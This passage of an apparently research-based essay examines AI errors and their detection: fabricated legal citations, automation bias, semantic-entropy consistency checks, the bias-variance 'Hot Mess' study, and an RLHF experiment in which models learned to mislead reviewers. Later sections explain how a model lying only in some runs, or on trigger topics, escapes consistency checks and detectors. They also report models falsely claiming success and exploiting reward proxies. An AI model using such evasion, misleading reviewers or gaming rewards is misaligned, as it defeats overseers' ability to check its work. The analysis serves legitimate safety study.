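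### Easy to check and still missed

None of these errors needed an expert to catch them. An official could have searched the publisher's catalogue for Crawford's book, and Mata's lawyers could have looked for the decisions in a legal database before filing. The errors got through because nobody looked up the sources, and nothing suggests that any system was trying to hide them. Reading for plausibility wasn't enough. Charlotin told the news agency AFP that legal citations are easy to fake because they always have the same format, and that no lawyer knows every past case, according to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026).

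Where checking is as poor as in these cases, twenty ordinary mistakes are almost as harmful as two well-placed lies. Suppose the checkers in the worked example catch nothing. The nineteen random errors in routine reports then do 19 units of harm and the one in a hard report does 20, for a total of 39. The two deliberately placed falsehoods do 40. The selection factor falls from about 18 to about 10 because avoiding ineffective checks gives a system no advantage. The remaining factor of about 10 comes from the higher stakes of the hard reports.

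These cases don't show how poor checking usually is, because they include only the errors that somebody caught. In an NPR report carried by MPR News, Charlotin said he suspected there were "many, many, many more" than he had recorded. If courts notice half of the filings with invented material, the 2,184 known cases imply about 2,200 unknown ones, and if they notice one in ten, almost 20,000. The database can't show which figure is closer, because it has no record of filings that fooled everyone.

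The same problem distorts the recorded mix of errors. Fabricated citations may be the largest group in LawDistrict's analysis partly because they are the easiest to expose. A simple search exposes a case that does not exist, but somebody has to read the opinion to find that a real case was misdescribed. Misdescriptions could therefore be more common than fabrications and still be found less often.

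Errors are even less likely to come to light outside the courts. Australia's Department of Finance asked Deloitte what it had done to ensure that similar errors did not "remain undetected elsewhere", according to an *Australian Financial Review* article reposted by Media Dragon (2025). Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025) reported that the finance department also asked other departments whether they had concerns about the firm's work. Asking departments is a weak test, because the employment department had no concerns about its own report until a journalist called.

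### Automation bias

Deadlines and carelessness explain some of this, but people also check machines less than they should even when they have time. Because of automation bias, or over-reliance on a machine's suggestions, someone may follow a wrong suggestion despite evidence against it, or miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. Researchers have studied this bias since the 1990s, originally among pilots. A tool that is usually right makes the bias worse, because each check that finds nothing makes the next one seem like a waste of time. In KIOS's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026), Charlotin says the courts have this problem because "AI is just too good — but not perfect".

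*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025), a preprint, reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT as well as ordinary medical references. Half of the doctors, chosen at random, received unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

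The doctors with unaltered advice averaged 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, and those with partly wrong advice averaged 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 7 to 21. If the whole loss came from the three cases with wrong advice, the doctors lost about 28 points on each.

The trial does not show that they would have done better without AI. Every doctor had access to it, so the second group may have scored lower partly because it missed good advice in three cases, rather than because bad advice misled it. The sample was also small, and a doctor with a real patient can order another test. Still, these were trained people with other references to hand and no reason to trust the tool blindly, and wrong advice was enough to lower their scores.

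The trial is also relevant to deception because its errors were deliberate. The researchers chose where to put them, as a deceptive system might, but were not trying to exploit the doctors' checking habits. The trial does not show whether deliberate errors are harder to catch than ChatGPT's own, because it was not designed to compare the two and the doctors in the comparison group received no planted errors.

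### Did people stop relying on the tools?

In the worked example, an office that stopped using the system after one caught error avoided most of the harm from random mistakes. After *Mata*, some observers expected a similar effect across the legal profession. In *AI Hallucination Cases*, a blog post about Charlotin's database, Willison (2025) says he hoped in 2023 that the story would "inoculate" lawyers against making the same mistake, a hope he now calls naive.

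For three years the figures supported his change of mind. Legal Reader reports 526 documented US cases in all of 2025 and 574 in the first half of 2026. Penalties grew too. In March 2026 a federal court ordered a lawyer in Oregon to pay $109,700 in sanctions and costs, which KIOS describes as a possible record. In the same report, Charlotin said that ten cases had recently come from ten courts in a single day.

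The trend may since have turned. The number of cases worldwide fell in both the second and third quarters of 2026, according to research described in *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations* (Keckley, 2026). The database total can still grow during such a fall because it is cumulative and includes older cases as people report them. The lower numbers could mean that users have become more careful or that the tools invent less. Judges might also have stopped writing about a problem that no longer surprises them, and recent quarters may look low because some cases have not yet been counted.

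Counts like these provide little evidence about whether someone who has been caught stops relying on AI. Thousands of people file documents in court, and most of those in the database may be first offenders who never expected to be caught. One case from Louisiana provides more direct evidence, and there the lawyer kept relying on AI. A law clerk found fabricated quotations in the first draft of his brief. He asked Claude, the chatbot that had written the draft, to correct them, and filed the result without reading it. The judge then found seven quotations that were invented or misrepresented, fined him $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course, The Straits Times reports.

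Deloitte reacted differently. It told officials that it had used no AI to review the defective report, and the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations confirmed that people had done the new citations by hand, according to HCAMag. So Deloitte withdrew AI from one task on one report, after a public scandal. The department kept the report and its recommendations, and described the changes as "a small number of corrections" in the notice for the *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review Final Report* (2025). Neither response is much like the strict office's, so the model without withdrawal probably better describes how people behave.

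### Mediocre AI that people trust

If people miss easy errors and keep using the tools that make them, AI might do great harm without any deception. *Slopworld 2035*, an essay by the blogger titotal, describes an extreme case. AI that is less capable than people ruins them through hype, overconfidence, greed and contempt for expertise, whereas most stories in which AI destroys humanity involve a system much cleverer than people. The story begins with the decline of a small architecture firm and ends in nuclear war. titotal considers this outcome very unlikely, but argues that it is in some ways more likely than the usual scenarios. One advantage is that it doesn't require superhuman AI.

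The court filings and the Deloitte report support the early steps of this argument. People handed skilled work to tools that were not good enough, and they trusted the results. The argument's next step is that people lose the skills they would need to notice the errors. According to GSMinfo, Lord Sales of the UK Supreme Court has raised the concern that the technology may make lawyers less skilled, but his remark is not a measurement of skill loss.

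There is much less evidence for the later steps. The documented harms are mostly fines, wasted hours and damaged reputations, and some lawyers who cited invented cases still won because they were right on the merits. For errors to cause a catastrophe, they would have to reach decisions with very high stakes, and the people making those decisions would have to be as careless as a lawyer with a deadline. The closest example is the false report about the Chinese ship, which officials rechecked before anyone boarded. Random errors also don't consistently favour one outcome. An invented precedent can help either the plaintiff or the defendant, so a large number of errors need not push a country towards any particular disaster, although they could do a lot of scattered damage.

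titotal's scenario also depends on people continuing to trust the tools as the failures pile up. The first years after *Mata* fit that assumption quite well, but if the fall in court cases in 2026 reflects greater care among users, it took them about three years to start learning.

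## Asking the same question many times: what repetition catches and misses

Mata's lawyers asked ChatGPT a second question about the cases it had invented, and it replied that they existed. They would have learned more by asking the original legal question again in a new conversation, where the first answer could not influence the second. If ChatGPT had made the cases up on the spot, it would probably have named different ones the second time. This consistency test requires no legal database or expert, so it might also help with other outputs that are hard to check.

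### How semantic entropy works

Repeated answers usually differ in wording, so the test has to distinguish changes in wording from changes in meaning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) do this in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (*Nature*) by measuring how much the answers vary in meaning.

A program asks the model the same question several times (ten in the main tests), changing only the random seed, which affects the model's choice among likely words. It then groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, so that neither could be true without the other. A language model makes this judgement. It needs to see the question, because the bare word "Paris" entails nothing until one knows that somebody asked for the capital of France. Finally, the program works out the probability p of each group and calculates

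semantic entropy = −Σ p log p

where Σ means adding up over all the groups. The standard version gets p from the probabilities that the model assigned to its own answers. Some systems don't reveal these, so there is also a discrete version, in which p is simply the share of answers in each group. Farquhar and colleagues found that it works about as well.

Suppose an officer asks an assistant ten times which club Maccabi Tel Aviv last played in the UK, and the assistant makes up an answer each time.

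| Answer | Number of runs | p | −p log₂ p |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Ham | 4 | 0.4 | 0.529 |
| Arsenal | 3 | 0.3 | 0.521 |
| Leeds | 2 | 0.2 | 0.464 |
| Celtic | 1 | 0.1 | 0.332 |
| Total | 10 | 1 | 1.846 |

The semantic entropy is about 1.85 bits, using base-2 logarithms. If all ten answers disagreed with one another, it would be 3.32 bits, the maximum for ten samples.

Now suppose the error is systematic, and the assistant names West Ham in all ten runs, each time in different words. The answers form only one group, so p is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the semantic entropy is 0. A true answer repeated ten times would also score 0.

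Repeating a question can still reveal uncertainty that doesn't show in a single answer. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) gives an example in which Qwen 0.5B, a very small model, answered a multiple-choice question. The correct answer was B, but the model chose D, and the probabilities it assigned to its own words suggested complete certainty. Five fresh samples gave D, A, B, D and C, for a semantic entropy of 1.922 bits.

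The grouping step can separate compatible answers or combine different ones. When Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, some answers gave the year and others gave the exact day. The program put these compatible answers in different groups and treated the model as uncertain. OATML's *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, a blog post by the Oxford research group behind the paper, reports that the program also treated "brain" and "central nervous system" as the same answer to a question about which part of the body encephalitis inflames.

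### How often it spots a wrong answer

Farquhar and colleagues tested six open models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families on five sets of questions, covering trivia, general knowledge, biology, real Google searches and school mathematics. Some questions came with a passage containing the answer, but the researchers withheld these passages because the models made too few mistakes to study when they had them.

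Each method's score is its AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen correct answer as more trustworthy than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790 over the 30 combinations of model and question set. Ordinary entropy, which treats every change of wording as a change of answer, averaged 0.691. Asking the model whether its own answer was true averaged 0.698, and a classifier trained on the model's internal states averaged 0.687.

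When semantic entropy compares a right answer with a wrong one, it rates the wrong one as more reliable about a fifth of the time. This figure understates how well the method detects arbitrary errors, because the wrong answers in the test also included mistakes that the models make consistently. The models date from 2023, and the result is only weak evidence of how many errors by current systems are arbitrary.

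Most of the reports in the worked example would contain many claims, which complicates the test. A model that writes a biography twice may describe the person's family first in one version and their career first in the other, even when the facts are the same. Farquhar and colleagues therefore used a program to split GPT-4's biographies into separate claims and write questions that each claim might answer. GPT-4 answered every question three more times, and the program compared these answers with the original claim. On 150 claims about 21 people, this worked better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

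OATML estimates that the method takes about ten times as much computing as a single answer, which is a small amount for a report that might lead to armed personnel boarding a ship.

### Mistakes that repeat

Farquhar and colleagues claim to detect only what they call confabulations, wrong answers that are also arbitrary, meaning that an irrelevant detail such as the random seed can change them. They list three other sources of falsehood that the method does not address. A model may have learned a common misconception from its training data, it may reason or generalise badly in a systematic way, or it may "lie" in pursuit of a reward. OATML's post also warns that the method won't catch deliberate deception.

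(The terminology is not settled. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) uses "confabulation" for almost the opposite, a wrong answer that survives every rewording of the question. If at least one rewording produces the right answer, it calls the error a "semantic illusion".)

Later studies show that models repeat mistakes often enough to matter. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports a test in which LLaMA3-8B answered general-knowledge questions ten times each. For about 12 per cent of its hallucinations, all ten answers were identical. Identical answers score exactly zero for uncertainty, so no stricter threshold could catch these errors without also rejecting every consistent correct answer. The proposed remedy is to train models to give more varied answers when they are uncertain.

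The method does much worse on questions that people often get wrong. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) measured semantic entropy on *TruthfulQA*, a test set of questions about common misconceptions, with five samples per question. It got a score of 0.58 on the same scale from 0.5 to 1. Wrong answers varied slightly more than correct ones on average, but far too little for reliable detection. Readers are also unlikely to question a common misconception, so these falsehoods can pass both a consistency test and a reader's plausibility check. The same may be true of errors selected for approval, though these studies did not test them separately.

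Better models may not make fewer of the errors that repetition misses. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) found that errors a model repeats in every sample stay as frequent, or become more frequent, as models get larger. Four common detection methods, including some that don't rely on consistency, did poorly on these errors. A "cross-model probe", which uses a second model, improved detection. A second model helps to the extent that it makes different mistakes, and there is some evidence that different models' errors become more alike as the models get more capable.

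How much repetition catches also depends on temperature, the setting that controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words. *HACK* (2025) found more high-certainty hallucinations when it lowered the temperature from 1 to 0.5. At temperatures close to zero, ten runs will mostly produce the same text, so their agreement does almost nothing to confirm the answer.

Invented citations are another difficult case. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) studied a related entropy measure of how confident a model is as it writes. On questions about citations, higher confidence tended to accompany wrong answers, and the paper concludes that checking a citation requires looking it up. This suggests that repeating the question might not have spared the lawyers that work.

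Repetition may also catch some errors that seem confident. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) examined nine Qwen and Llama models at the point where each settles on an answer. In 16 to 47 per cent of hallucinated outputs, depending on the model, the correct answer still had a probability of at least 0.2. If a fresh run also had a 0.2 chance of producing the correct answer, ten runs would include it at least once about 89 per cent of the time.

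Suppose the office with 1,000 reports adds a consistency test that removes 80 per cent of the random errors, on hard and routine reports alike, but neither of the two lies, because the system tells them in every run. The expected harm from random errors falls from 19.9 units to about 4, while the harm from the lies stays at 36. The office is safer, since the total falls from about 56 units to 40. But the selection factor rises from about 18 to about 90, and the lies account for nine tenths of the remaining harm.

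### Splitting error into bias and variance

The value of repetition therefore depends on how much of a system's error varies from run to run. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured this for several models in *The Hot Mess of AI*, as part of a fellowship programme at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. They wanted to know whether more capable AI will fail by consistently pursuing a wrong goal or by being a "hot mess" that pursues no goal consistently.

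They used a standard formula from statistics:

error = bias² + variance

When a model answers the same question many times, bias is the distance between its average answer and the correct one, and variance is how much the individual answers scatter around that average. A model that wrongly names West Ham every time has only bias, while one that picks a club at random each time has a good deal of variance. Statisticians usually measure bias and variance across many models trained in slightly different ways, but Hägele and colleagues measured them across repeated runs of one fixed model.

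Their main measure is error-incoherence, the total variance over a set of questions divided by the total error. At 0, every error is consistent across runs, and at 1, errors come entirely from variation between runs. Because it measures what kind of errors a model makes rather than how many, a model can become more accurate and more incoherent at once if its consistent errors disappear faster than its inconsistent ones.

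The models were Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 family, all current in summer 2025. They answered multiple-choice questions from GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, and MMLU, a test of general knowledge. They also fixed software in SWE-bench, where automated tests check the fixes, and answered questions such as whether they would resist being shut down. The team normally took at least 30 samples per question. In a separate experiment, they trained small models to imitate an optimiser, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function.

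### Longer reasoning, more scattered errors

The clearest finding was that error-incoherence rises with the length of a model's reasoning or the number of actions it takes. This held for every task and every leading model in the study. Harder questions tend to require more reasoning, so difficulty might explain the pattern. To control for this, Hägele and colleagues split the answers to each question at the median reasoning length. The longer half had much higher error-incoherence but about the same accuracy.

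The effect of model size depended on task difficulty. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. On easy MMLU questions, their remaining errors were more consistent than those of smaller models. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though this trend was noisy. In the optimiser experiment, larger models reduced bias much faster than variance, so they came closer to the right target on average but did not follow it reliably.

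The team also tested the effect of combining answers. They collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question, each giving a probability for every option. They averaged these answers in groups of up to 32 and compared ten groups at a time. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, as theory predicts, and bias did not change.

For example, if half of a model's error is bias and half is variance, averaging 32 answers removes almost all of the variance but leaves 52 per cent of the original error. Nearly all of the remaining error is bias, so averaging 32 more answers would barely reduce it, and the user might mistake the stable result for a reliable one.

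Hägele and colleagues note that averaging over attempts is often impractical for an AI that acts in the world, because the AI can't undo each attempt before making the next. This is less of a problem when the AI only writes and people decide how to act, since an analyst can request the same assessment 32 times before anyone boards a ship.

### Industrial accidents or a wrong goal?

In a blog post about the paper, Hägele and colleagues infer that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. They imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, and the plant melts down. They reason that capable AI will take on longer and harder tasks, and that errors on such tasks are mostly variance.

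They still think bias matters. They argue that if AI is unlikely to develop a consistent goal of its own, researchers should worry relatively more about consistent goals that training instils by mistake. One example is reward hacking, where a system finds a way to earn reward without doing what its developers wanted.

Repetition also misses consistent errors that arise because training rewards whatever looks right to a rater, which is a slightly wrong target. We can learn little about these errors from the experiments, because Hägele and colleagues believe their tasks had no serious mismatch between what training rewarded and what people wanted. They worry that such a mismatch, where it exists, would come to dominate the error as models improve, since capability reduces the other sources of error but not this one. A perfectly capable system trained on approval would reliably produce whatever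 raters approve of, including falsehoods they can't recognise.

In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a post on LessWrong, a forum focused on AI risk, RobertM argues that the paper's technical definition of incoherence has little to do with the word's ordinary meaning. Under that definition, a broken model that gives the same answer to every question would count as perfectly coherent, while a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as extremely incoherent. RobertM sees no reason to rule out that the second model would pursue goals contrary to human interests.

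RobertM also disputes the evidence on model size. The original abstract emphasised that larger models are more incoherent "in several settings", but RobertM reads most of the experiments as showing that coherence stayed the same or improved with size. RobertM objects that small models in the optimiser experiment missed the target because they lacked ability, not because they were inclined to pursue something else. RobertM also says the paper "basically assumes away" deceptive schemers, systems that behave well during testing while hiding other aims.

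*another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* questions the finding that longer reasoning goes with more varied answers. For many questions, a short argument can plausibly support only one or two of the possible answers, while a long argument could lead to any of them. The correlation would then come from the questions, whatever model was answering them. Comparing long and short answers to the same question doesn't rule this out. The correlation would still be real and useful for deciding when to ask again, but it would be weaker evidence about how AI systems work.

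One of the researchers replied to RobertM that the team agreed with some of the points. The researcher suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name for what the team had measured, and accepted that some of the writing overstated the implications, especially for AI much more capable than people. The paper now uses "error-incoherence" instead of "incoherence", and the blog post now calls the results "a piece of evidence" for its account of future failures instead of "evidence".

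In a longer reply, a member of the team defended the basic approach. He trusts measured trends across models more than thought experiments about superintelligence, and he denies that the paper ignores deceptive schemers. He argues that a schemer would consistently achieve some outcome that people don't want, so its scheming would show up as bias.

The critics are right that the experiments provide little evidence about superintelligence. All the main tasks have known correct answers, so they could not have revealed a hidden aim that only appears when nobody can check. The finding about length seems more reliable as a practical guide to current models. It favours consistency tests, because it suggests that repetition helps most on long, difficult work. The reply about schemers doesn't account for a deceptive system that deceives in only some runs, and this gap matters for detecting deception.

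### A lie in one run out of fifty

Suppose a model answers a question truthfully in 49 out of 50 runs. In the other run, it reasons differently and lies to achieve some outcome. That one lie fits the definition of strategic deception as well as lying in every run would.

One version of the formula that Hägele and colleagues use is based on the Brier score. If the true answer is written as (1, 0) and the lie as (0, 1), a model that lies in one run out of 50 has an average answer of (0.98, 0.02). The squared bias is therefore 0.02² + 0.02², or 0.0008. A lie differs from the truth by 1 in both places, so its squared error is 2, and the average over 50 runs is 0.04. The remaining 0.0392 is variance. By this measure, 98 per cent of the error is variance, although every wrong answer was a deliberate lie.

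If a model lies in a fraction q of its runs on a question, the variance share is 1 − q. A model that lies in one run in 50 on every question therefore has a variance share of 98%. If it instead lies every time on one question in 50 and never on the others, its overall rate of lying is the same, but the variance share is zero. The measure depends on whether the lies vary between runs or between questions, and it doesn't show whether the model was trying to mislead.

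Someone trying to avoid detection may also have good reason to vary their behaviour. In the ticket inspection example, 2.5 per cent of passengers travelled without a ticket in equilibrium. If every passenger decided at random before each trip whether to buy a ticket, and went without one 2.5 per cent of the time, 97.5 per cent of their "error" would be variance, even though their fare dodging is deliberate.

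Repetition easily exposes a lie that appears in only one run, even if nobody can verify the answer. If a reviewer receives the lie and asks ten more times, there is an 82 per cent chance that all ten answers contradict it. But the reviewer has to compare them with the first answer. In their main tests, Farquhar and colleagues calculated semantic entropy from ten fresh samples and judged accuracy on a separate answer. If that separate answer were the lie and the ten samples were all true, the semantic entropy would be zero. Their method for biographies avoids this problem by including the original claim in the calculation.

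Repetition is less useful for finding out in advance whether a model ever lies in this way. There is a 55 per cent chance that none of 30 answers to a question will contain the lie. And if something in the question triggers the lie, such as a topic or a sign that the reader can't check the answer, every answer will contain it, and the semantic entropy will be zero however it is calculated.

### A share of variance is not a share of harm

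Error-incoherence gives wrong answers of the same size equal weight, however much harm they cause when someone acts on them. Suppose that in the worked example each report has a 2 per cent chance of a random error in every run, and the two lies in hard reports appear every time. Variance then makes up about 89 per cent of the total error, but the two lies cause nearly two thirds of the undetected harm (36 of roughly 56 units).

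*notes on the hot mess theory of ai misalignment*, a response to a 2023 essay that inspired the paper, proposes asking how much a system influences its environment instead of how coherent it is.

An AI that drifts off task at a nuclear plant might make one random error that does more damage than a thousand consistent lies about trivial matters. The bias-variance formula doesn't account for the stakes of a decision or the chance that somebody catches the mistake in time.

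## A 2024 experiment in which training for human approval made errors harder to see

Training that rewards whatever looks right to a rater can leave a model with errors that recur in every run, so running it again doesn't reveal them. It might also make those errors harder for a reader to notice. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this second effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They paid people to judge a language model's answers from before and after approval training, and compared how many wrong answers the reviewers accepted. In some other experiments, researchers ask an AI to write misleading text. Here nobody instructed the model to mislead, so the mistakes that reviewers accepted are errors selected for winning approval.

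### Correctness, human judgement and the training proxy

Developers commonly train chatbots on human ratings with a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Because human ratings are too slow and expensive to collect for every answer, developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict them. The chatbot then writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the chatbot more likely to give the kinds of answers that score well.

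Wen and colleagues distinguish three rewards. The first is true correctness, which the developer wants but which may take experts with unlimited time to establish. The second is human judgement, which one person makes in a few minutes. The third is the training proxy, the automatic score that training increases. Because the proxy imitates human judgement, it can inherit people's blind spots, and answers that exploit them may fool real reviewers too.

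To compare the three, the researchers needed tasks with known answers. One was QuALITY, a set of questions about passages averaging about 5,000 tokens, or nearly 4,000 words. They cut each question to two options, the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, and the model had to choose one and argue for it. They tried two reward models as proxies on this task. The "task-specific" one imitated earlier human judgements of such arguments, and the "general" one learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users pick the better of two chatbots' answers.

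The other task was APPS, a set of programming problems with an average of 34 tests each. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test for its problem. In a pilot study, reviewers wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program, so the proxy rewarded any program that passed the two simplest official tests. This score correlated more strongly with reviewers' judgements (0.59) than true correctness did (0.49), and almost as strongly as two reviewers' judgements correlated with each other (0.63).

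### The reviewers and what they missed

Both models had 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which was small even in 2024. For each dataset, the researchers sampled 250 questions and had people judge the models' answers from before and after training. Thirty-five reviewers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged the reading answers. They could see the passage and had three minutes per answer. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests.

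The researchers screened the reviewers and paid them more for correct judgements. They dropped many recruits who did badly in a trial round, including some who simply agreed with the model. Reviewers on the reading task earned $3 for a correct judgement and $1.50 for a wrong one. Programmers earned $9 for a correct judgement made with full confidence and $1 for a wrong one. No reviewer knew which version of the model had written an answer or saw the same question twice. The researchers counted "not sure" as rejecting the output.

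| | Reading, task-specific proxy | Reading, general proxy | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Reviewers' error rate before training | 42.9% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
| Reviewers' error rate after training | 58.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% |
| False positive rate before training | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| False positive rate after training | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |

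Correctness barely changed in any of the three setups, so the rise in approval did not reflect better answers. The false positive rate, which is the share of wrong outputs that reviewers accepted as correct, was already high before training. After training, reviewers in the reading setup accepted about two thirds of the wrong answers, more than the half they would have accepted by tossing a coin.

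Reviewers put at least as much effort into checking the trained model's work as the earlier version's. In the reading tasks, they used the full three minutes on answers from both versions, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The effect was also widespread, with the error rate rising for 71 per cent and 76 per cent of the reviewers in the two reading setups and for 90 per cent of the programmers.

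The exact sizes of the increases are less certain. The false positive rates cover only questions that both versions got wrong, about 100 per setup given how the researchers drew their sample, so each increase has a margin of error of roughly 13 points. There were only ten programmers, and the test on their individual error rates barely reached statistical significance (p = 0.049).

### How the errors changed

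Before training, the model's wrong answers to reading questions were often easy to spot. The model might begin by defending one option and end by defending the other, or invent evidence irrelevant to the question. After training, it still invented evidence, but the evidence looked relevant and authoritative, and the model argued for one conclusion throughout. Its faulty causal reasoning was also harder to notice. Reviewers became more likely to accept a wrong answer with complete confidence.

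Wrong programs changed in a similar way. They contained fewer of the slips that reviewers look for first, and their structure was harder to follow, so reviewers relied more on their own tests. Before training, a wrong program typically failed the first of these tests, but after training, wrong programs could pass all of them. In one example, reviewers easily found the fault in the earlier version of a program, which failed fewer than half of the official tests, but accepted the later version, which failed nearly three quarters.

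An automatic check did no better. Other researchers had built a detector that reads a model's internal activity, and it almost perfectly recognised bad programs from a model deliberately trained to write flawed code when it saw a certain trigger. Wen and colleagues adapted the detector for their own model, where it was little better than guessing. A model trained for approval may have no internal sign that an answer is wrong, because its training never required it to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A detector that works on deliberately trained deception may therefore fail to catch errors that training favoured by accident.

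### Training on correctness instead

If the flawed proxy caused the change, training on true correctness should avoid most of it. To test this, the researchers rewarded the reading model only for right answers and the programming model only for programs that passed every test. They then had people judge a random 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness improved. Approval rose slightly in one task and fell in the other, and the false positive rate rose much less than under the proxies.

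Reviewers reacted differently on the two tasks. Programmers became more confident, and their confidence matched the truth better. With readers, the model became more accurate but less convincing. They often chose "not sure" because training had rewarded the right choice without improving the argument for it.

However, rewarding correctness doesn't determine what a model does when it fails. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (*When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, 2026) repeatedly trained small models on puzzles, rewarding only correct answers. Most of the models had first learned to admit when an attempt failed. Across 20 training runs, one model solved between 34 and 49 per cent of the puzzles, but the share of its failures that it admitted ranged from 26 to 90 per cent. Across 19 runs, a 7-billion-parameter model falsely claimed success in between 2 and 59 per cent of its failures.

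These runs differed only in details such as the order of the questions and the random choices made during training. Some other model families varied much less, and arithmetic puzzles are very different from office work. Still, a single training run may be a poor guide to the next, and each comparison in the 2024 experiment relied on a single run. A developer who wants a model to report its failures honestly has to measure that separately from accuracy.

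### A selection factor from persuasion alone

The programmers accepted 29.6 per cent of wrong programs before approval training and 47.9 per cent after it. If each accepted error does the same harm, the expected undetected harm from an error is about 1.6 times as high after the training as before it (47.9/29.6). The reading figures give similar ratios of about 1.6 and 1.5.

This ratio is a limited selection factor. It measures the effect of making errors more persuasive, and the errors were not deliberate. Because the comparison uses only problems that both versions got wrong, it leaves out the effect of choosing where to make errors, which produced almost all of the factor of 18 in the worked example.

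The two effects multiply if checking is equally good everywhere. Suppose the office with 1,000 reports catches 70.4 per cent of errors in both routine and hard reports, the same share that the programmers caught before approval training. A lie in a hard report then does about 10 times as much expected harm as a random error, only because the stakes are higher. If the lie is also as persuasive as the trained model's errors, it does about 17 times as much.

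Persuasion matters more for the total because it affects every error the system makes. In that office, twenty random errors do 11.5 units of undetected harm if they are as easy to spot as the untrained model's, and 18.7 units if they are as hard to spot as the trained model's. Two equally persuasive lies in hard reports would do 19.2 units. Approval training can make ordinary mistakes about as harmful in total as a couple of well-placed lies, even when no system is trying to deceive anyone.

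### Why a quick look at a sample may mislead

Wen and colleagues warn that developers might not notice this problem. Developers often train models towards flawed measures of quality and can usually tell that something has gone wrong by looking at a few examples. But a model that has become better at convincing human reviewers may convince developers too.

The warning applies to samples that people only read or test lightly. Suppose 20 per cent of a system's programs are wrong before and after approval training. Reviewers as good as the programmers in the experiment would correctly flag about 14 per cent of all programs before training and about 10 per cent after it, so the system would appear to have eliminated a quarter of its errors. A strict spot check, which runs the full set of tests, would find 20 per cent of programs wrong both times.

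### What the reward models could not see

Wen and colleagues presented their paper in 2025 at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, and described their method as standard practice. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) dispute that description. They had planned to build on the experiment but found problems in its code that they believe undermine its main conclusion.

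During training, both reward models for the reading task received the question, the two options and the model's answer with its argument, but not the passage. A table of training data in the original paper lists no passage among the inputs, but the text does not discuss the omission. Without the passage, a reward model can hardly distinguish a true answer from a false one and can only score how plausible the argument sounds. The human reviewers in the final test had the passage.

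The model under training was not much better off, because the code cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o, a more capable model, whether the shortened passages still contained enough information to determine the right answer. For 86 to 88 per cent of the questions, it judged that they did not. So in most cases the model could only guess and argue well for its guess. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, their models chose the same letter about 98 per cent of the time, whatever the question.

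They then gave both models the whole passage, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, and had the model reason before answering. Training with the general proxy now raised accuracy from 49 to 72 per cent, whereas in the original experiment accuracy had stayed at about 50 per cent.

It is unclear which change mattered most. When Chandna and colleagues kept the new model and prompts but hid the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the passage explains much of the improvement. But accuracy also no longer fell as the proxy score rose, and that fall was the sign of reward hacking they were looking for. The original pattern may therefore depend on the particular model or prompts. They did not repeat the human study, so this test couldn't show whether wrong answers had become more convincing to people.

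The original paper's first author told them that human judges in earlier research had also worked without seeing the full story. They reply that those judges had other help, such as a tool that marked which quotations were genuine. They accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has happened in real products. In those cases, the feedback came from users rather than paid raters.

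### What survives

The critique does not undermine the human measurements. Reviewers who could see the passage, and who earned more for being right, accepted many more wrong answers from the trained model. The reading result still shows that a model can become more convincing when it is wrong if its judge cannot check anything, but it no longer supports a claim about ordinary RLHF. A careful developer would not train a reading model this way, but the setup resembles feedback on hard-to-check outputs, where human raters may also have only plausibility to go on.

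The programming result is better evidence about approval training, because its proxy ran the programs. A correct program that fitted the length limit would always earn the reward, yet approval still rose without a matching rise in correctness. But the experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, and Chandna and colleagues suggest that the limit on program length may have encouraged denser code that people found harder to read. They did not rerun the programming experiment, so the ratio of 1.6 has been neither replicated nor refuted.

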